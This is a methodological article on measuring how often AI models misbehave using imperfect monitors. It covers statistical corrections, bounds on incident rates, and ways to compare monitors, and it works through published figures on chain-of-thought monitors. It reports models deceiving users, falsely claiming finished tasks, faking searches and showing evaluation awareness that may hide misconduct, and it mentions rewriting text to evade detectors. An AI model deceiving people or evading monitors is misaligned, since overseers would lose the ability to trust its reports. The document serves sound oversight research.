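Only 1.5% of the tests were positive, so the infection rate could be as high as the upper limit of 16% only if the test missed about nine in ten infections. Three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the weak prior allowed sensitivities that Gelman and Carpenter considered unrealistic. Under the stronger prior, if the typical sensitivity were about 83%, most studies would have a sensitivity between 78% and 87%.

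The central estimate was 1.6% with either prior, but the upper limit depended heavily on the assumed variation in sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter argue that other methods don't avoid this choice. The Stanford team's assumption that the error rates never vary was itself a very strong prior.

If a developer has tested a monitor on three kinds of attack, pooling the results would understate the uncertainty about a fourth kind, and a weak prior could make the interval's upper limit too high to be useful. The developer should publish the prior and show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

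### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. Reviewers label a random sample of the traffic, and the analyst measures how far the monitor's flag rate in that sample differs from the true rate. The analyst then subtracts the difference from the flag rate in the rest of the traffic:

estimate = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in sample − incident rate in sample)

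Suppose the monitor flags 3% of all traffic. In a sample of 600 sessions, it flags 20, and reviewers find that 8 are bad. The monitor overcounts by 12 in 600, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated incident rate is 1%.

The labelled sample usually determines how precise the estimated rate is. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applied the method to 17.7 million tweets that a language model had classified, and found that almost all the uncertainty came from the much smaller set with human labels.

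Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction if the labelled cases are drawn at random from the same data. They also examine a tuned version that multiplies the monitor's contribution by a number λ, which the analyst chooses to minimise the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 0 removes that contribution, and setting it to 1 gives the standard method.

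The next table applies their formulas to a true rate of 1.3% and a sensitivity of 80%, with 600 randomly chosen labelled sessions and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The margins are rough because the labelled sample would contain only about eight bad sessions.

| Method | Margin of error, 2% false positive rate | Margin of error, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.6 points | ±0.6 points |
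| Standard prediction-powered inference | ±1.2 points | ±0.5 points |
| Direct labelling, ignoring the monitor | ±0.9 points | ±0.9 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.8 points | ±0.5 points |

With a 2% false positive rate, the standard method is worse than ignoring the monitor, because the monitor's mistakes outnumber the incidents. The tuned version gives the monitor about a third of its normal weight. With 600 labels, it is as precise as direct labelling with about 800, a modest gain. With a 0.1% false positive rate, the monitor is much more useful.

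### When the traffic changes

Lee and colleagues prefer the less precise Rogan-Gladen correction because, they say, it remains unbiased when the calibration data and the new data differ. They show this for one kind of difference, in which the share of true cases changes but the two error rates don't. This kind of difference is common because developers often fill calibration sets with bad cases to measure sensitivity.

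In their simulation, the true rate in the new data was 50%, while the rate in the calibration data ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed centred on 50%. With a calibration rate of 25%, the formula for prediction-powered inference would give 40% on average, because a monitor's net overcount depends on how many cases are bad.

The claim doesn't hold if the error rates change. In the previous section's example, growth in security work raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2.5%. A company that still used 1% in the Rogan-Gladen formula would estimate nearly 1,800 bad sessions when there were 100, and more traffic would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

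Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their result requires fixed error rates, and that differences in the length, style or type of text could change those rates. They suggest measuring error rates separately for each type of case, correcting each type's count and then combining the results. In the example, separate corrections for office work and security work would remove the error. The method works only if the company can identify the types that matter and has enough labels for each, and it doesn't help if attackers adapt within a type.

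Prediction-powered inference handles any of these changes if reviewers label a new random sample from current traffic, but with old labels it can be just as wrong. The Twitter researchers, for example, had to assume that their classifier's errors stayed constant throughout the study period.

Pinterest draws validation samples from the same daily traffic it measures. False positives can make violations appear to rise, so before accepting a sudden increase as real, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the detections that most influence the estimate to experts. If the labelling model is at fault, they remeasure its error rates and correct the figures for the affected days.

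## What can be concluded when the error rates are known only within ranges?

The methods in the previous section need either reliable error rates or fresh labels from current traffic. A developer with neither may still be able to justify a range, such as a sensitivity between 60% and 95%, and work out which incident rates are consistent with it.

The analyst states a range for each unknown input, discards the combinations that contradict the data and reports every result that remains. The two ends of that range of results are the worst-case and best-case bounds. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2021) describes it as finding bounds on an unknown quantity from imperfect data and weak but credible assumptions, without forcing a single answer. Stoye traces his starting point to the economist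 Charles Manski's work in 1989.

Stoye wanted to know how many people had caught COVID-19 early in the pandemic, when only a small part of the population had taken a test. Let τ be the share of people tested and γ the share of those tests that were positive. If the test gives no false positives, at least γ × τ of the population was infected. The upper bound is 100%, because the data set no limit on infections among people who tested negative or took no test. Adding a range for sensitivity gives:

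γτ / highest sensitivity ≤ infection rate ≤ γτ / lowest sensitivity + (1 − τ)

The last term allows for the possibility that everyone who took no test was infected.

A company that monitors only part of its traffic can use the same formula. Suppose it monitors 80% of sessions and the monitor flags 2% of them, with no false alarms and a sensitivity between 70% and 95%. The incident rate across all sessions is then between 1.7% and 22.3%. Nearly all of the width of that range comes from the unmonitored sessions.

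Stoye narrows his bounds by assuming that infected people were at least as likely as others to get tested. If the company likewise assumes that bad sessions are at least as likely as harmless ones to be monitored, the upper bound falls from 22.3% to 2.9%. The assumption is reasonable if the company monitors its riskiest traffic first, but unsafe if an agent or attacker can move to a channel that the company doesn't monitor.

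### The deception figures for GPT-5

When a monitor covers all the traffic of interest, the remaining uncertainty comes from its error rates. For example, OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor run on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor checked for responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, such as false claims to have completed a task. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking.

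OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. Correcting the flag rates requires the false positive rate, which depends on the share d of deceptive conversations in that dataset:

false positive rate = sensitivity × d / (1 − d) × (1 − precision) / precision

OpenAI does not give d or the size of the dataset alongside these figures. The next table shows what different values of d would imply if the monitor had the same error rates on real traffic.

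| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate for o3 | Corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | impossible |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | impossible |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |

With an even split, the monitor would wrongly flag about a fifth of honest responses, so it would have flagged at least that share of real traffic, but it flagged far less. Either deceptive conversations were a small minority of the dataset, or the monitor raises fewer false alarms on real traffic than it did in the test. The second explanation is plausible because developers often include difficult cases in their tests.

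Applying the 81% precision directly to the real flags would not solve the problem, because precision rises with the base rate. If a monitor raises some false alarms and has the same error rates on both models, its precision must be higher on the model that is deceptive more often, so it cannot be 81% for both.

Stoye makes a similar criticism of earlier COVID-19 bounds by Manski and Molinari, who started by assuming that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. This implies that at least 10% of people who test negative are infected, regardless of the test results. If 10% of tests were positive, it would also imply a sensitivity between 22% and 53%, which Stoye considers far too low. He prefers to start from sensitivity, because an analyst can defend a range for it without first assuming how common the infection is. The same argument favours starting from sensitivity and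 specificity for a monitor.

### Bounds on the rate and on precision

Suppose the monitor's sensitivity on real traffic is between 60% and 95%, and its specificity between 98% and 100%. These ranges are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

For a given flag rate, the estimated rate of deception rises as sensitivity falls, because the monitor must have missed more cases. It also rises as specificity rises, because fewer of the flags are false alarms. The highest estimate therefore combines the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity, and the lowest estimate combines the opposite extremes. For gpt-5-thinking, the correction formula gives:

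highest rate = 0.021 / 0.60 = 3.5%

lowest rate = (0.021 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.11%

The same calculation for o3 gives a range from 3.0% to 8.0%.

The next table shows all four combinations of extreme values for 100,000 responses from gpt-5-thinking, of which the monitor flags 2,100.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Deceptive responses | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
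| 60% | 100% | 3,500 | 1,400 | 0 | 100% |
| 95% | 100% | 2,211 | 111 | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 98% | 172 | 69 | 1,997 | 4.93% |
| 95% | 98% | 108 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.86% |

Which row is the worst case depends on the quantity of interest. The first row has the most deception, but its precision is perfect. The last row has the least deception, but 19 in 20 flags are false alarms. An analyst should therefore calculate the bounds separately for each quantity.

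The last two rows also show that higher sensitivity can mean lower precision. With flag rate p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

precision = s × (p − f) / (p × (s − f))

If the number of flags is fixed, a more sensitive monitor implies fewer deceptive responses in the traffic. That leaves more honest responses that the monitor can wrongly flag, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. The effect is tiny here, and specificity accounts for almost all the variation in precision. If the monitor raises no false alarms, precision is 100% at any sensitivity.

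The flag rate can also rule out part of an assumed range. If a monitor flags deceptive responses more often than honest ones, its false positive rate can't exceed its flag rate, so its specificity here must be at least 97.9%. An analyst who assumed specificity could be as low as 95% should discard the values below 97.9%, which would leave a lower bound of zero on the share of deceptive responses.

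A range of this kind is not a confidence interval. The calculation gives no reason to think that values near the middle, such as the midpoint of 1.8% for gpt-5-thinking, are more likely than values near the ends. The bounds can also be sensitive to rounding. OpenAI gives the flag rate only as about 2.1%, and using 2.05% or 2.15% instead would change the lower bound to 0.05% or 0.16%.

### Comparing two models with one monitor

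The range for o3 starts at 3.0% and the range for gpt-5-thinking ends at 3.5%, so they overlap. For gpt-5-thinking to be the more deceptive model, however, the monitor would need a sensitivity near 95% and a specificity near 98% on o3, and a sensitivity near 60% and a specificity near 100% on gpt-5-thinking.

If the monitor has the same error rates on both models, the difference between the true rates is:

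gap = (4.8% − 2.1%) / (s − f)

Within the assumed ranges, s − f is between 0.58 and 0.95, so the gap is between 2.8 and 4.7 percentage points. Since s − f cannot exceed 1, the gap would be at least 2.7 points for any error rates that are the same for both models, provided the monitor flags deceptive responses more often than honest ones. The ranking therefore depends on whether the monitor's error rates are the same for both models, and hardly at all on the values of those rates.

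The ratio between the two rates is less certain. It equals (4.8% − f) / (2.1% − f), where f is the false positive rate, so o3 was deceptive 2.3 times as often as gpt-5-thinking if there were no false positives, and 28 times as often if specificity was 98%. The data support the conclusion that deception fell by more than half, but not a precise percentage.

The ranking assumes that the monitor has the same error rates on both models, and the analyst can calculate how far those rates would have to differ to reverse it. With no false positives and a sensitivity of 84% on o3, o3's rate is 5.7%, and the rate for gpt-5-thinking would be higher only if the monitor's sensitivity on that model were below about 37%. If sensitivity were 84% on both models and there were no false positives on gpt-5-thinking, the ranking would reverse only if the false positive rate on o3 were above about 2.8%.

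A shift toward subtler deception could reduce the monitor's sensitivity even if it detected each kind of deception equally well in both models. Suppose it catches 90% of blatant deception and 30% of subtle deception, and that 90% of o3's deception is blatant. Its overall sensitivity for o3 is then 84%. If only half of gpt-5-thinking's deception were blatant, sensitivity would fall to 60% and that model's deception rate would be 3.5%, still well below o3's. The blatant share would have to fall to about 11% to reverse the ranking.

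Other results in OpenAI's report support the ranking. When researchers disabled the browsing tools that a task required, they classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In impossible or obstructed coding tasks, the figures were 47% and 17%. However, OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure in similar situations, which weakens this evidence. In a later addition to the report, OpenAI found that monitors could, on average, infer more from gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought than from o3's. This makes it less likely that monitoring was much less sensitive for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, although the tests used a different set of tasks.

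The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of deception. In one category that OpenAI measured, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 because it more often left out citations that its instructions required. In many of these cases, there was nothing relevant to cite.

The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the section on deployment is less conclusive than the one between gpt-5-thinking and o3. OpenAI's monitor raised flags at the two lower severity levels in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. If there were no false positives, equal rates of minor misconduct would produce these figures if the monitor's sensitivity on Astra were 70% of its sensitivity on Sol. Sensitivity would have to differ much more to explain the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3, since the monitor's sensitivity on gpt-5-thinking would have to be 44% of its sensitivity on o3.

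The evidence suggests that sensitivity was lower for Astra than for Sol, because OpenAI judged these cases from the chain of thought, which is less monitorable in Astra. Astra also expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If this awareness changed its behaviour, the flags could understate misconduct in real use even with a perfect monitor. Among tasks where neither model expressed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

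### What OpenAI has disclosed since GPT-5

Later reports give more information about OpenAI's monitors but don't always include error rates for the measurements they publish. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often that model would deceive users. The estimates come from having the model continue past conversations and labelling the results automatically, but the section that presents them gives no sensitivity or specificity for the labelling.

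Another part of the same report shows why even measured error rates may need a range. In a test of scheming, the sensitivity and specificity of a chain-of-thought monitor both appeared to fall. Staff examined the errors and found that the monitor often flagged broadly suspicious conduct, while the grader that supplied the reference labels checked for one particular failure. OpenAI concluded that the fall was probably due more to this mismatch than to a real change, and it planned to drop the test until it had a better version. The sensitivity estimate also came from relatively few true cases.

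In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then used the same automated graders to measure how often each occurred after release. They acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, but their error bars cover only sampling error. Grader error is less of a problem when comparing forecasts with later measurements than when taking a measured rate as the true frequency, because a grader that makes the same mistakes both times distorts both figures in a similar way.

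For example, Williams and colleagues report that in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In a sample of 700,000 responses, roughly the size they used, the sampling margin would be about ±4 per 100,000. But a false positive rate of 0.035% would be enough to produce all the flagged responses, so the flags alone cannot rule out a true rate of zero unless the grader's specificity is known to be above about 99.96%.

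OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives much more detail about sensitivity. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious misconduct, classifying each ten times. The monitor rated these transcripts as serious 97.6% of the time, and it rated 63 borderline transcripts as serious 69% of the time. Treating the 97.6% figure as a result from 21 independent cases gives a Wilson interval from about 81% to nearly 100%.

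OpenAI also estimated how well the monitor would detect kinds of misconduct that its instructions don't describe, by removing the description of one category at a time and rerunning the monitor on examples from that category. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, but it still put 95% of them in one of the top two levels, which are the ones reviewers mainly read. A defensible range for sensitivity could therefore extend from below 50% for unfamiliar misconduct to nearly 100% for clear examples of familiar kinds.

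These tests improve the upper bound on the true rate more than the lower bound. The monitor rated about 0.01% of simulated coding responses as serious for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. With no false positives and a sensitivity of at least 40%, the true rate would be no more than 0.025%. To show through testing that the flags were not all false alarms, OpenAI would need to establish a false positive rate below 0.01%. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false flags, so reading the flagged transcripts would be far quicker.

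OpenAI also describes a case where two models may not share the same error rates. It removes personal details from ChatGPT conversations before analysing them, and believes that this may cause false positives when the monitor looks for fabricated facts. It also believes that the effect may differ between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor found more fabrication by GPT-5.5, but the assumption of equal error rates that made the comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking robust may not hold here.

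### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The range of results is wide because of what the analyst doesn't know about the monitor. For gpt-5-thinking, the upper bound is more than 30 times the lower one, which can be criticized as too vague. A single estimate is easier to report but requires extra assumptions. The analyst can add those assumptions one at a time and show how much each one narrows the range.

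| Assumption | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags deceptive responses more often than honest ones | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Sensitivity is at least 60% | 0% to 3.5% | 0% to 8.0% |
| Sensitivity is 60% to 95% and specificity at least 98% | 0.11% to 3.5% | 3.0% to 8.0% |
| The same, and reviewers confirm 80% of the flags on gpt-5-thinking and 90% of those on o3 | 1.8% to 2.8% | 4.5% to 7.2% |
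| The same, and sensitivity is exactly 84% on both models | 2.0% | 5.1% |

The fourth row shows the value of checking a random sample of real flags. Its reviews are hypothetical, and it ignores sampling error and reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers confirm a share v of the flags, the true rate is p × v / s, which can be calculated without the false positive rate. The two models' ranges then no longer overlap, so the ranking holds even if the monitor's sensitivity differs between the models, as long as it stays between 60% and 95% on both.

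The last row gives exact answers only because it assumes sensitivity is the same on real traffic as in the test. A developer who publishes 2.0% should state that assumption so that a reader who doubts it can use the row above instead. Stoye borrows Manski's phrase "incredible certitude" for conclusions that are more definite than the evidence allows.

Wide bounds can still settle some questions. In early 2020, some people speculated that COVID-19 was no deadlier than influenza, which would have required a very large number of undetected infections. Stoye's bounds left the number of infections in Italy uncertain, but by mid-April their upper limit was low enough to put the death rate among infected people well above that of influenza. In the gpt-5-thinking example, we can conclude that fewer than 5% of responses were deceptive, because this holds throughout the assumed ranges, but not that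 fewer than 1% were, because that holds in only part of them.

The bounds are only as credible as the ranges assumed for the error rates. Stoye used a sensitivity between 70% and 95%, a range that the medical literature supported at the time and that Cornell University had used to plan its reopening. A developer can start with the intervals from its own tests, then widen them to cover results on other test sets, adversarial tests and unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. It should choose the ranges before it sees the flag rate, because afterward it may be tempted to pick ranges that give a reassuring result.

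### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far do not account for sampling error in the flag rate. To include it, the analyst can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the flag rate, then use its lower end to find the lowest incident rate and its upper end to find the highest. If the assumed error ranges are right, the resulting range contains the true incident rate at least about 95% of the time.

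The next table does this for a 2.1% flag rate, using the same sensitivity and specificity ranges as before. The sample sizes are illustrative.

| Responses monitored | 95% interval for the flag rate | Range for the incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4% to 3.2% | 0% to 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% to 2.4% | 0% to 4.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% to 2.2% | 0.01% to 3.7% |
| Unlimited | exactly 2.1% | 0.11% to 3.5% |

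Beyond 100,000 responses, monitoring more traffic changes the result very little.

If the error ranges also come from test samples, each may miss the true value. With separate 95% intervals for the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 15%. Using 98.3% intervals for all three limits that chance to about 5%.

This method is cautious, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. For the monitor in the previous section that flagged 300 of 10,000 sessions, this method gives an incident rate between 0% and 3.6%. Lee and colleagues' method gives a narrower range, 0% to 2.8%, because it treats the three sampling errors as independent and allows for them partly cancelling out.

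An analyst can use the narrower interval when the only uncertainty comes from random sampling. Uncertainty about whether a test set resembles real traffic, or whether a monitor works equally well on a new model, doesn't cancel out as random sampling errors can. In those cases, the analyst should repeat the calculation across the whole range of plausible error rates and report the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. A report on gpt-5-thinking based on 100,000 responses could then give a range of 0.11% to 3.5% from uncertain error rates alone, and 0.01% to 3.7% with sampling error included.

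## How should two monitors be compared?

A buyer may need to choose between two monitors for the same traffic. The choice is easy if one catches more bad cases and raises fewer false alarms, because it is better at any base rate and however serious each kind of mistake is. More often, one monitor has the higher sensitivity and the other has the lower false positive rate. Researchers often combine the two error rates into a single score, but different scores can rank the same monitors differently.

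### What single scores hide

Two monitors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in how many false alerts they raise, as the first section showed, because AUROC averages a monitor's sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. A company that can tolerate only rates below 1% uses one hundredth of that range. A monitor that caught nothing at false positive rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

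The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) shows how much F1 changes with the base rate by writing it in terms of the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f:

F1 = 2bs / (b(1 + s) + (1 − b)f)

A monitor with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has an F1 of 0.99 if half of the test cases are bad, 0.66 if 1% are bad and 0.17 if 0.1% are bad. (The post gives about 0.33 for the 1% case, which doesn't match its own formula.) So F1 scores from test sets with different base rates are not comparable.

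*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a score called g-mean² to compare how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour in models that misbehave at different rates. In its basic form, the score is sensitivity times specificity. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The base rate of misbehaviour doesn't affect the score, which helps when comparing models but is a drawback when choosing a monitor.

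The next table compares two monitors that have the same g-mean². The last three columns assume 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad.

| Sensitivity / specificity | g-mean² | F1, half of cases bad | F1, 0.1% bad | Bad sessions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 90% | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.019 | 99 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 90% / 99% | 0.891 | 0.942 | 0.151 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

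F1 is slightly higher for the more sensitive monitor when half of the sessions are bad, and much higher for the more specific one when bad sessions are rare. At the lower base rate, the more sensitive monitor catches nine more bad sessions but raises 8,991 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. G-mean² is the same for both monitors, so the base rate, rather than the user, determines how many false alarms count as much as one miss. That number is 999 at this base rate and would be one if half of the sessions were bad.

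A product also doesn't show which error caused a low score. In the OpenAI tests where misbehaviour could be confirmed from the model's actions or output, low scores came mostly from false positives. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell that a nudge had changed a model's behaviour. In one setting, the monitor detected explicit nudges more often than implicit ones but also raised more false alarms, so the scores were almost equal (0.486 for explicit nudges and 0.496 for implicit ones).

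One poorly measured error rate can also determine the score. In another setting of the same study, part of the specificity estimate came from only 15 cases, and the monitor wrongly flagged all of them. Using the specificity from those cases would have made g-mean² zero, while using the specificity measured for implicit nudges would have made it 0.82. The researchers chose not to report a score.

### Different versions of g-mean²

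OpenAI calculates g-mean² differently for different kinds of test. Some tests measure whether a monitor can recognise the method a model used to solve a maths or physics problem. Guan and colleagues had no sound way to define negative cases for these tests, so they set specificity to 1, which makes the score equal to the sensitivity.

Other tests ask whether a monitor can tell that a hint influenced a model's answer. Here the score is:

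g-mean² = adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without it)

The adjustment is needed because the model would sometimes have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks this answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, so a monitor that flags 60 of the 85 scores 100% after the adjustment. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise answers as it would without the hint, the hint caused 80 of the 85, and the monitor caught at most 75% of those 80.

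*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted sensitivity is an upper bound on the true sensitivity, and that collecting more data may not eliminate the difference. It adds a second version of the score that uses the lower bound. If one monitor scores higher on only one version, that is weak evidence that it is better at recognising the hint's influence.

Chance can also distort this score, because researchers can calculate it only for questions where the hint appears to have had an effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which a model seemed to become harder to monitor late in training. The model had largely stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, and many of the cases that still looked deliberate were probably ordinary mistakes. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the question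 qualifies, and calculates the score from the rest. Under this rule, too few questions qualified late in training to report a score.

### Comparing at a fixed false positive rate

Comparing the two monitors' sensitivity at the same false positive rate is often more useful. The tester chooses each monitor's threshold to give that rate on cases outside the test set, then measures both error rates on the test set. Guan and colleagues note that this is common in AI control, the study of safeguards that work even if a model is trying to cause harm, but they left it for future work.

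The number of alerts reviewers can handle can determine the false positive rate to use. If a company has 100,000 sessions a day and its reviewers can read 500 alerts, the rate can't be much above 0.5%. The company could also have reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring sessions from each monitor and count the bad ones. This compares the monitors under the actual workload and doesn't require an estimate of the false positive rate.

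If the monitor is supposed to stop an agent, the timing of its flags matters too. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. On attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, their monitors of agents' actions had an AUROC of 0.95, but every monitor they tested was poor at flagging these attacks at the right time. A company that needs to interrupt sessions might prefer a different monitor from a company that reviews them only after they end.

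### Policy caps for text detectors

Jabarian and Imas use the term "policy cap" for the highest false positive rate a user will accept. They adjusted each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and then compared how many AI texts each detector missed.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. The human texts were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews, all from before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote 1,992 matching texts of similar length. The ranges in the next table cover the four AI models.

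| Detector | Human texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | AI texts missed at a threshold of 0.5 | AI texts missed at a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% | 0.8% to 23.0% | 0.4% to 13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25% to 2.9% | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

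At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa missed very few AI texts because it flagged almost everything. Jabarian and Imas conclude that Pangram is the only detector that meets a 0.5% cap on the share of human texts wrongly flagged without losing accuracy on AI texts.

GPTZero's AUROC was at least 0.96 in every genre, yet it caught no AI texts when its false-positive rate was capped at 0.5%. The cap allows nine errors in the 1,992 human texts, and GPTZero made about 14 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gives most texts a score close to 0 or 1. No usable threshold met the cap, so the only way to comply was to flag nothing. But the Wilson interval for 14 errors in 1,992 texts is 0.4% to 1.2%, so GPTZero's true false-positive rate could be within the cap, and a new sample could lower its miss rate from 100% to below 3%.

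The sample supports the claim that Pangram meets the 0.5% cap on this mix of texts when the threshold is 0.5. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts at that threshold, so the 0.15% limit calculated earlier applies, and its miss rates were 1.3% to 2.7%. The sample doesn't support the same claim with the miss rates in the cap column. Jabarian and Imas calculated those at a threshold that flagged about 10 of the human texts, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 0.9% for the false positive rate. The true uncertainty is larger because they chose that threshold using the same texts.

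The sample can't support the same claim for most individual genres. With no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.3% for novels but 1% for news, 1.5% for blogs and 3% for restaurant reviews. The study also includes a cap of 0.01%, which the sample is too small to test. One error in 1,992 texts is 0.05%, the rate Jabarian and Imas report for Pangram under this cap.

The ranking can also change if writers try to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, which rewrites them to look human-written. Depending on the genre and AI model, GPTZero then missed 26% to 77% of them, while Originality.ai missed at most 21% and Pangram at most 5%.

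### Weighing misses against false alarms

A fixed rate treats all false positive rates below the cap as equally acceptable. If the user can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the comparison can take both errors into account. Let k be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per case, measured in false alarms, is:

cost = k × b × (1 − s) + (1 − b) × f

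The first term is the cost of missed bad cases, and the second is the cost of false alarms on harmless ones. Monitor A has a lower expected cost than monitor B if:

k × b × (s_A − s_B) > (1 − b) × (f_A − f_B)

Suppose monitor A has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, monitor B has 70% and 0.5%, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The two monitors are equally good when the base rate b satisfies b / (1 − b) = 0.045 / (100 × 0.2), so b is about 0.22%. Above that rate, A is better. A also has the higher g-mean² (0.855 compared with 0.697) at every base rate, including those below 0.22%, where B is better.

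Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit, the basis of a method that Vickers and Elkin published in 2006. It starts with the share of all cases that a monitor rightly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = b × s − (1 − b) × f / k

Multiplying net benefit by k gives the amount a monitor saves compared with having no monitor, so expected cost and net benefit always rank monitors in the same order. The next table shows both for 100,000 sessions. A net benefit of 40 means the monitor is as useful as one that catches 40 bad sessions with no false alarms.

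| Base rate | Cost with A | Cost with B | Cost with no monitor | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,100 | 800 | 1,000 | −41 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5,995 | 3,500 | 10,000 | 40 | 65 |
| 1% | 14,950 | 30,495 | 100,000 | 851 | 695 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, A is worse than having no monitor, because its false alarms do more harm than it prevents by catching bad sessions. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, A would be better than B at any base rate above about 0.02%.

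A and B could also be the same monitor at two thresholds. Lowering the threshold reduces the expected cost if each extra percentage point of false positives adds more than (1 − b) / (b × k) points of sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.1% and k = 100, that is about 10 points. Moving from B to A adds only 4.4 points of sensitivity for each extra point of false positives, so the company should keep the higher threshold. If both tools have adjustable thresholds, the company should find the threshold with the lowest expected cost for each tool and then compare the tools at those thresholds.

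### Testing both monitors on the same cases

A tester who gives two monitors different cases can't tell whether one is better or just had easier cases. Running both on the same cases removes this problem and usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose monitors A and B examine the same 200 bad sessions.

| | B flagged | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 164 | 16 | 180 |
| A missed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
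| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Monitor A's sensitivity is 90%, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 93%, and monitor B's is 84%, with an interval of 78% to 88%. Both monitors had the same 200 sessions, and each interval includes uncertainty about how hard those sessions were. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't show that the monitors are equally good.

The 20 sessions on which the monitors disagree provide the relevant evidence. A caught 16 of these and B caught 4. If the monitors were equally sensitive, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time (McNemar's test). The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity is roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, so A is probably better. The tester should repeat the comparison on harmless sessions to compare false positive rates. If sessions come in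 groups, a cluster bootstrap can give the interval for the difference.

An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't show that two monitors are equal. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 30 of 297 imitations and GPTZero missed 32. Their true miss rates are probably within about two percentage points of each other if they missed almost the same passages, but either could be better by more than four points if they missed entirely different ones. To claim that two monitors are equivalent, a tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that every difference in the interval is smaller than that.

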